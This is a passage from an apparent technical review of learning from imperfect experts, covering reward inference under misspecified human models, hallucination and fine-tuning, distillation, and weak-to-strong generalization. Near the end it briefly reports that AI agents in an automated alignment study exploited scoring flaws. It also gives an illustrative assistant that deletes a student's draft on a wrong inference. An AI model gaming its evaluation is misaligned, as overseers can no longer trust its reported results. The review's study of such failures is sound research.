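2. Some absurd pairs need only a few more lines than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always produces the policy. Another combines a planner that takes whatever gives the most immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. These pairs are among the shortest possible.
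3. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two negations, so the true explanation and its opposite have nearly the same length.
4. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the program longer.

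The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. But the third step is enough to leave the choice between $R$ and $-R$ undecided. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone who already knew the right explanation could invent a language in which it is a single character.

Nobody seriously believes that the woman hates tea. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject this explanation because of *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs we already hold about people and cannot have learned from behaviour alone. Less extreme cases are harder, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an action was a mistake.

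### Which assumptions help

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Boltzmann rationality gives no way to choose between these explanations. Under a model based on temptation, one could even infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

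Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This reduces the number of explanations but leaves the anti-rational one in place, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. For example, if the observer knows that someone wants to reach a marked square and sees them go straight to it, the observer can rule out the anti-rational explanation.

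Calibrating T15's decoder depended on the second assumption, because the green circle gave his team a goal that they couldn't have got from his neural activity alone.

People can also say what they want. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too, and an anti-rational speaker might describe the opposite of their wishes. To use statements as evidence, the learner must therefore assume that people usually try to describe their wishes truthfully, which is much easier to accept than a detailed theory of why they miss deadlines.

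### Learning the person's errors from data

If the goals of some tasks are known, a program can use those tasks to learn how a person errs, then use what it learned to infer the person's goals in other tasks. Shah and colleagues modelled the person's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. They trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then kept it fixed and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. In a second version, they learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal.

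They tested both versions on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and giving in to temptation. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was an inaccurate planner, and the loss from this was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. A more accurate network would reduce this disadvantage, but the 2019 result supports starting from known human biases over learning everything from data.

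Learning one specific kind of error is more manageable. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people choose sensibly given what they believe about the controls, and that these beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a user thinks that a full push of a joystick moves the cursor 1 cm, when it actually moves it 2 cm. If the target is 1 cm away, the user pushes fully and overshoots. A cloned policy would learn to overshoot. So would Counter-BC, because the error is consistent. A program that knew the user's belief could work out that the user wanted to move the cursor 1 cm, and could then give half a push instead.

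To learn such beliefs, Reddy and colleagues have people perform tasks with known goals. A program then searches for beliefs about the controls under which the recorded actions would have been nearly optimal. One task is not enough, because a belief that any button leads straight to the goal would explain every action. With several tasks, a single set of beliefs has to explain actions aimed at different goals. The researchers can also restrict the search to beliefs in which the user confuses one available action with another, which excludes beliefs in movements the device could never make.

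Once it has the user's beliefs $T_\phi$, the program can help without knowing the final goal. It takes the user's action $a^h$, works out which situation the user expects next, and chooses the real action most likely to bring that about:

$$a_t=\arg\min_a\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t,a^h_t)\,\|\,T^{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s_t,a)\big)$$

Twelve people played a spacecraft-landing game. The beliefs the program inferred explained their actions better than the game's real physics did, and the program used those beliefs to help them play. In a simulated navigation task, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred wrong rewards from users with false beliefs about the controls, but inferred accurate ones when it used the learned beliefs. The method assumes that these beliefs don't change, which suits a practised user who still finds the controls confusing better than it suits a beginner.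 Even a practised user's beliefs can change, as happened when one of the monkeys' internal models shifted towards an altered interface.

### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

No behavioural model will be exactly right. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct type of error with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. In its simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than differences between the types of error did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they didn't notice a larger one further away. If the learner assumes they saw both, it will infer that the larger reward isn't worth much to them.

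If the model is correct, a person's errors can even help. Someone who always takes the best action reveals which one it is, but not how much better it is than the others. The frequency of a person's errors would contain that information.

Skalse and Abate study which wrong assumptions are harmless. In their framework, a person with true reward $R^*$ behaves according to one model, $g$, while the program assumes another, $f$. With unlimited data, the program finds a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

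$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

They then check whether $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same best policies and, as a stricter test, whether they rank all policies in the same order.

The optimality model fails under any misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality is much more robust. Under Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward has the right best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the truly best actions most often. But to get the whole ranking of policies right, everything in the model except $\beta$ has to be correct. Maya's Monday walk doesn't meet even the weaker condition if she would usually make the same choice in ignorance, because her most frequent action would not be the best one.

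None of the three standard models tolerates an error in how much the person values later rewards, or in what their actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that such an error, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite.

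For example, suppose a person values a reward one step later at 0.99 times its immediate value. Reward function A does not depend on the kitchen. Reward function B is the same except that it adds 99 for entering the kitchen, subtracts 1 for each further step there, and subtracts 100 for leaving. Going in and straight out again adds $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$, and longer visits also add nothing, so A and B lead to the same behaviour.

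Suppose the program assumes a factor of 0.98. It then calculates that a short visit under B adds $99 - 98 = 1$, so walking in and out of the kitchen increases the total reward under B. But the person behaves the same way under A and B, so the program infers the same reward in both cases and must be wrong about at least one. A smaller error in the factor would do just as much damage if the kitchen numbers were larger, and the person's behaviour doesn't limit how large they can be.

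Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny differences in observed behaviour can correspond to nearly opposite rewards. If $\beta$ is 1 and tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, the person chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.01 more, they choose tea 49.75% of the time. A small recording error could therefore reverse the inferred preference. Someone who barely prefers tea loses little by getting coffee, but the reversal still counts as a complete failure under the distance, which does not depend on the overall strength of preferences.

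#### A more optimistic result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, for continuous actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. However, the proof uses an unusual person, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset.

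They exclude such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward, $\tilde{\theta}$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ the assumed one. Then

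$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde{\pi})\big]$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the log-concavity assumption holds. Halving the divergence between the model and the person halves the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues also bound this divergence for specific biases, but the bounds can be very loose. With five actions and rewards between −1 and 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.90 gives a bound of about 9. By comparison, the divergence between always taking one action and choosing among all five at random is only 1.6.

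Their experiments are more reassuring. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. For one test, they recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They cloned a policy from these recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the program a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more human behaviour the model contained, the better the program inferred the location of the landing pad.

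The two pairs of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward, including ones that give a bonus for visiting kitchens, whereas each of Hong and colleagues' experiments infers a single number. Skalse and Abate object that rewards with similar parameters can imply opposite preferences, and that many rewards usually fit the data equally well. But they also say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. An engineer who needs to infer only where someone wants to land is therefore in a much better position than one who needs to infer everything that person values.

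#### A bias that more data does not remove

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the effect of assuming the wrong rationality parameter. If the person acts with $\beta_E$ and the program assumes $\beta$, the person's shortfall from what the program considers optimal is at most

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\Big(\frac{\beta_E}{\beta}-1\Big)^2 C$$

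where $C$ depends on the reward and the environments. A mismatch of 20% gives a limit four times as high as a mismatch of 10%. The learned policy's guarantee worsens in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and more demonstrations do not remove this bias.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless, because the two analyses measure different things. A wrong $\beta$ scales all rewards by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But Villin and colleagues' learner acts with some randomness instead of always taking the highest-ranked policy, and the size of the rewards determines how random it is. If the person was more random than the program assumed, the learner will also act more randomly.

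Their analysis also covers people who are slightly mistaken about the task, but only if a single reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment. Maya does not meet this condition. A liking for the longer street would explain her route on Monday, but not why she changed it once she knew the café had closed.

### When inference beats copying

Villin and colleagues also compared inference with copying on problems where the effects of actions varied between environments. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall in reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree in one set of problems, while some were much more alike than others in the second set.

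| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward inference, several environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inference, most informative environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Inferring a reward was worse than cloning when the demonstrations came from only one environment, and better when they came from several. But much of the improvement in the first column came from the variety of the data, since an imitation method that also used several environments did nearly as well. When all the environments contained the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well. These results are close to a best case for inference, because the simulated expert behaved exactly as the program assumed.

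Inferring the expert's intention is most useful when the learner must act in new conditions or has different abilities from the expert, since the goal may stay the same while the right actions change. It also works well when the possible goals are few and the person's errors have a known form. The method that guesses a cursor user's target from the cursor's path meets both conditions, because there are only 400 squares to choose from and the cursor strays according to a simple rule.

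If the learner will do the same task in the same conditions as a competent expert, copying the expert is usually safer than inferring a reward and maximising it. A good clone's errors tend to stay close to something the expert did. A program that maximises a wrong reward may choose actions that no expert would consider, and a more powerful planner will find more of them.

To check which approach suits their problem, engineers can set aside some tasks whose goals they know, hide those goals from the program, and let it infer them. They can then compare how well the program and a clone achieve the real goals. Comparing only how well each method predicts the person's actions would favour the clone whenever the person makes predictable mistakes.

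## What do language models learn from imperfect teachers?

When engineers fine-tune a language model on written answers, the expert that writes them may be a person, a stronger or weaker model, or the same model given a worked solution. The expert has information the learner lacks, and the reverse is often true.

### Copying answers without the knowledge behind them

Language models sometimes make false statements that sound plausible and confident, which researchers call *hallucination*. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman blamed part of the problem on behaviour cloning. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model saw this fact in pretraining, its earlier training on a huge body of text, the example trains it to answer from what it has already learned. Suppose another example pairs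 a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model has never come across the film, this example trains it to produce a name without any basis for it.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out Schulman's argument at length and adds that, conversely, a model trained on another model's answers may learn to say "I don't know" when it does know the answer.

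*Policy averaging* gives the same result. Let $x$ be the answer and $h$ the knowledge that the writer has and the model lacks. As *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out, the best imitator answers with probabilities

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then answering as confidently as someone who knew it. A cloned model will also ask for clarification as rarely as the writer did, even though it needs clarification more often.

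Suppose the writer can answer 70% of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest, while the model knows 50% of the answers. If the model can't tell which questions the writer knew, it will say "I don't know" 30% of the time, whether or not it knows the answer. It then withholds an answer it knows on 15% of questions and guesses on 35%. In practice both figures should be lower, because the model tends not to know the obscure facts that the writer doesn't know.

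Schulman proposed using cloning to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. A comment under Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. But that measurement covered tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer doesn't depend on what the model remembers. Other comments raised the better objection that fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the model might simply learn the new fact.

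### New facts and old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first put each factual question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a fine-tuning set of fixed size.

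The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. With longer training they did. A simple formula describes accuracy on new test questions, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted so far, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. When half the dataset is known facts and half is unknown, a model that has fitted only the known facts scores about 40.6%, and one that has fitted both scores 36.4%.

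In an extreme case, the team trained the model only on facts it didn't know. With early stopping, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had originally known best, but after full training it answered only 55.8%.

These results show that learning unfamiliar answers makes a model less accurate, but they don't quite test Schulman's argument. He was concerned with questions the model can't answer, and most of this damage was to answers it had known. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) test his argument more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a model's hallucinated answers tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If those answers are "I don't know", the model tends to say that instead.

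#### Guessing or forgetting?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cloned guessing from two other explanations. One is that the model runs out of room for facts, and the other is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They invented places, assigned each to a country and trained a small model on them. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. In both cases the model learned every new fact.

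After fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the codes. With names that were partly code, the drop was in between. After a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. These differences are evidence against a general habit of guessing, which should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts with both kinds of name. The result at a million facts is also evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacked capacity for the new facts.

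Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a model of memory in which each name has an internal representation $k$, a list of numbers. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Milan is in Greece" changes in proportion to

$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and the brackets measure how similar the two representations are. A random code resembles no real city, so learning about it leaves Milan almost untouched.

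This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting. It doesn't rule out cloned guessing, since a model can distinguish codes from city names and might learn to guess only about codes. The experiment also didn't test how the model answers questions about real places it hadn't learned about. Interference could cause most errors on familiar questions, and cloning could cause some of the guessing on unfamiliar ones.

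To reduce forgetting, the team used a form of *self-distillation*: they kept a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised the new model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. The frozen copy acts as a second expert, as the original openpilot model did for the adapted driving policy. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

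The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data, in which most examples aren't bare facts. Standard fine-tuning on this data left the model 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. Self-distillation reduced the drop from the peak to 1.7 points.

### Why a model guesses even without fine-tuning

A model would hallucinate even if it had read only true statements, so fine-tuning on unknown facts can't fully explain hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out someone's birthday if it has never seen it.

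The proof uses an estimate due to Alan Turing: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Let $s$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of examples $N$. With very high probability, the model's error rate is at least

$$s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its confidence is from what the data justify. If $s$ is 20% and the model has seen 100 million examples, a well-calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the guarantee is less than 8%.

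A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because the model has to match text by people who mostly knew the birthdays they wrote down. This generalises Schulman's argument, with the whole pretraining corpus as the expert.

Kalai and colleagues blame evaluation for the survival of guessing after fine-tuning. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such marking even a 1% chance of being right beats "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

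$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Schulman's remedy depends on a scheme like this, because reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if the grader does.

### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" works only if the training examples match what that model doesn't know. Models know different things, so engineers have to probe each one and prepare labels for it, as *KARL* (2026) notes.

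*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows the harm a mismatch between training and benchmark can do. It tested models that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents, including two that had learned to decline whenever the documents didn't contain the answer. The smaller one correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before this training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The benchmark accepted answers from the model's own memory as well as from the documents, but the training had taught the model to withhold answers from memory.

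Suitable labels can come from the learner itself. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trains a model to decline questions on which its own answers have low probability. On six models, it found no detectable difference between this method and training with labels that show which answers were wrong. Training on the same hard questions without teaching the model to decline did not reduce hallucination. The method fails on facts about which the model is confidently wrong, because it only detects answers with low probability.

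### Copying a stronger model

In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and a large collection of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

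On tests of factual knowledge and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, even with more training data. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained a machine-learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was entirely wrong, a difference that raters without expertise could easily miss.

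Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers in the style of one factual test brought an imitator's score on that test close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a small amount of broad imitation data can't replace the knowledge a stronger model gained in pretraining, and that starting with a better model helps more. They didn't directly test Schulman's prediction that imitators would guess more often after imitation training.

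#### What later distillation changed

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. The 2023 imitators learned from a fixed collection of finished answers. Newer methods often train the student on answers it writes itself, using the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text as labels. This *on-policy distillation* resembles DAgger because the teacher's labels cover the student's own mistakes.

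Developers can also distil during pretraining, when there is far more data. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained teachers and students of several sizes on 50 billion tokens (pieces of text) each. Larger teachers improved smaller students on every measure, although the largest teacher wasn't always the best. So the 2023 failure came from training weak starting models on small, broad imitation datasets, and doesn't show that distillation can transfer only style.

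A teacher can even be smaller than its student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student on mathematics with a small expert as its teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the student's score rose from 38.9 to 54.4 with plain on-policy distillation and to 56.5 with the paper's own variant, both above the teacher's 51.8. Plain distillation lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test from 26.3 to 25.9. The paper attributes this to a limitation copied from the teacher, but a drop of 0.4 points could also be chance.

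### Training on a weaker model's labels

Imitation learning trains a student to match its teacher, so a student that outperforms its teacher seems to contradict the training objective. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

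Their procedure trains three models. The first is a small one, the weak teacher, which learns a task from correct labels. The second is a large one, the student, which learns from the teacher's labels on new examples. The third is another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels to show what it could do at best. The *performance gap recovered* is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{best case}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

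If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the best case 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. One was reward modelling, in which a model had to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Improvement from the best extra method |
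|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close | Training through models of intermediate size: clear gains, especially for large students |
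| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence method adds a loss term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. It helps when the student is right more often than the teacher, but it slightly harmed smaller students. No method worked on all three kinds of task.

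#### Two explanations

Random label errors can average out, but a weak teacher's errors depend on the question and recur on similar questions. Burns and colleagues suggest that these errors may still be hard for the student to copy. Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though larger networks can fit more complicated patterns.

Students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, because students fitted more of their teachers' errors after that point. Finding it required the correct labels, so this isn't a usable method.

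The other explanation is that the student already represents the task, and the weak labels only indicate which of its abilities to use. On many tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. Linear classifiers trained with correct labels on the large models' internal activity had an average accuracy of 72% before any fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on the weak labels, so even flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read out.

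Under both explanations, the experiments may overstate how well human supervision would work. Models trained on human text are likely to be good at predicting human errors, so they could copy those errors more easily than a small model's. Many of the tasks may also have appeared in the pretraining text, whereas nobody has written down examples of superhuman work.

#### When disagreement helps

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the first explanation precise. Let $f_w$ be the teacher's predictions, $f_{sw}$ the student's and $f^*$ the truth, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

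$$d(f_{sw},f^*)\;\le\;d(f_w,f^*)-d(f_{sw},f_w)$$

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the *misfit*, the paper's term for how much the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof is geometric. The student's predictions are the closest to the teacher's of any it can represent. Suppose it can also represent the truth, and any blend of two sets of predictions it can represent. Then the lines from the student's predictions to the teacher's and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

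Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can represent only straight lines. If the teacher's predictions follow the true line with some wiggles and a slight tilt, the student learns the tilt but not the wiggles. The student therefore fully inherits any systematic error it can represent. Being unable to match the expert is usually a disadvantage for a learner, but it helps here because the student can represent the true line and not the wiggles.

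Disagreeing with the teacher helps the student only when the disagreement (the misfit) comes from what the student can't represent, rather than from poor training. In experiments that trained only the student's last layer, which satisfies the blending condition, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with log loss.

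Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simple two-layer networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would mean a student error of about 0.01. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories all give the student some structural advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) or early stopping.

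#### Results since 2023

Researchers have since reproduced the effect with open models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. It attributes much of the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher is right on some examples where the student is wrong, so a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. If so, weak labels add knowledge as well as bring out abilities the student already had, and a teacher that makes the same mistakes as its student is less useful.

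A high PGR can also overstate how much a student learned from the teacher's labels. In *Trust Functions* (2026), the teacher scored 38.5% on a test of social common sense. The largest OLMo2 student scored 62.2% before training, 67.0% after training on the teacher's labels, and 70.3% after training on correct ones. The original formula measures progress from the teacher's score, so it gives the trained student a PGR of 90%, but it would give the untrained student 75%. *Trust Functions* instead measures progress from the untrained student's score, which gives 59%. The paper's own method, which learns when to trust the teacher, raised this to 73%.

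In the same experiments, a model trained on its own labels improved from 38.5% to 46.5%. Those labels gave the model no new knowledge, so part of the benefit of weak labels may come from practice with the form of the task.

In pretraining, whether a smaller teacher helps depends on the measure. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* found that smaller teachers improved larger students on unfamiliar text and on later tasks. But every smaller teacher made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting text like its training data.

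Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used weak-to-strong training to test whether AI agents can do research. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on small open models. Claude agents then worked for five more days, totalling 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

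Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways the team hadn't expected, and that the main bottleneck is now finding measures that resist this. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". A method that recovers nearly the whole gap for one pair of small models may therefore do little for another pair.

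### A model as its own better-informed teacher

A developer without a stronger teacher can use a copy of the model as the teacher and give it a worked solution. In SDFT, a 2026 method that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the teacher copy is given an expert's demonstration and the student learns from its own attempts. This is also self-distillation, but the teacher has information that the student lacks, unlike the frozen copy that protects old facts.

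The extra information can create an imitation gap, and the choice of loss affects how the student responds. Let $z$ be the solution, $p_z$ the teacher's probabilities when it sees $z$, and $q$ the student's. Ordinary log loss makes $q$ the average of $p_z$ over all the solutions that seem possible to the student. SDFT uses the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_z)$. For a single choice, the best student is then

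$$q(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_z(a)\big]\Big)$$

This is a geometric average, which gives little weight to any response that some version of the teacher considers very unlikely.

Suppose ten answers seem equally likely to the student. A teacher that sees the solution assigns 86% probability to the right answer, 1% to each wrong answer and 5% to an expression of doubt. A student trained with log loss expresses doubt 5% of the time and otherwise guesses. With the reversed divergence, it expresses doubt 24% of the time, because doubt is the only response to which the teacher assigns a reasonably high probability whichever answer is right. But if seeing the solution reduces the teacher's probability of doubt to 0.1%, the student trained with the reversed divergence expresses doubt only about 0.6% of the time and almost always guesses.

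The second case may be closer to practice, because the model that Kim and colleagues studied expressed far less doubt when it had the solution, and training on those answers made it worse at mathematics. Choudhury and Sodhi's household-task student, however, improved from 65.7% to 82.1% in one round with a teacher that was a copy of itself with access to the solution. In that study, the teacher could not reveal the solution, and wrong guesses did little harm.

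Self-distillation can also reduce guessing if the student learns a behaviour it can apply without the answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, in which the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute but the opening rate isn't given. Reasoning models often notice the missing information as they work and answer anyway. An instruction to decline such questions helps, but only while it is in the prompt.

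The method trains this behaviour into the model without correct answers or labels showing which questions are answerable. Ten training steps on the payphone problem raised the accuracy of two Qwen3 models by nearly 20 percentage points across seven benchmarks in mathematics, history and science. That gain was larger than the gain from the instruction itself or from one pass through more than a thousand training problems. The models could already detect the missing rate, so they only had to learn to act on it. A question about a birthday the model doesn't know is harder, because nothing in the question shows that the model lacks the answer.

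## Can a second source of feedback reveal and correct a wrong expert signal?

A policy can match its labels closely even when the labels are wrong. Engineers therefore need other evidence to detect a wrong expert signal, such as whether the cursor reaches its target or how often a supervisor takes over. They can sometimes use the same evidence to train a policy that does better than its expert.

### Good predictions, poor control

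The cursor decoder that best predicts intended movement on recorded data often does not give the best control. Willett and colleagues cite an experiment that varied how many milliseconds of neural activity a Kalman filter combines before each update. Combining 150 milliseconds gave the best predictions, but 20 milliseconds gave better control, presumably because users could correct errors sooner.

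Simulations published in 2019 tested a decoder calibrated with ReFIT's labels. When the targets were small, the gain was too high and the smoothing too low, so the cursor circled the target instead of stopping. When the targets were large, the cursor was slower than it needed to be. Five rounds of recalibration did not fix this, because the gain kept falling and the smoothing kept rising without settling at the best values. The fitting procedure does not account for how precisely the user has to stop.

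The alternative is to measure performance in use. A higher gain brings the cursor to the target sooner but makes it harder to stop there, so total time is lowest at some middle setting. To find that setting without trying every value on the user, Willett and colleagues modelled how each person steers the cursor, accounting for visual delay and decoding noise. They fitted the model to a few minutes of use at one setting and predicted performance at others. Across 134 blocks of use by three people, the predictions explained over 70% of the variation in each of four performance measures.

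### Evaluating a decoder when the goal is hidden

Outside such tests, nobody tells the system which goal the user wants. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) study a robot that must infer a user's goal from a series of noisy decoder outputs. During calibration, when the goals are known, an engineer counts how often the decoder outputs goal $j$ when the user wants goal $i$. These frequencies form the confusion matrix $C$. In use, a planner combines the outputs over time and steers the robot towards the goal that currently seems most probable.

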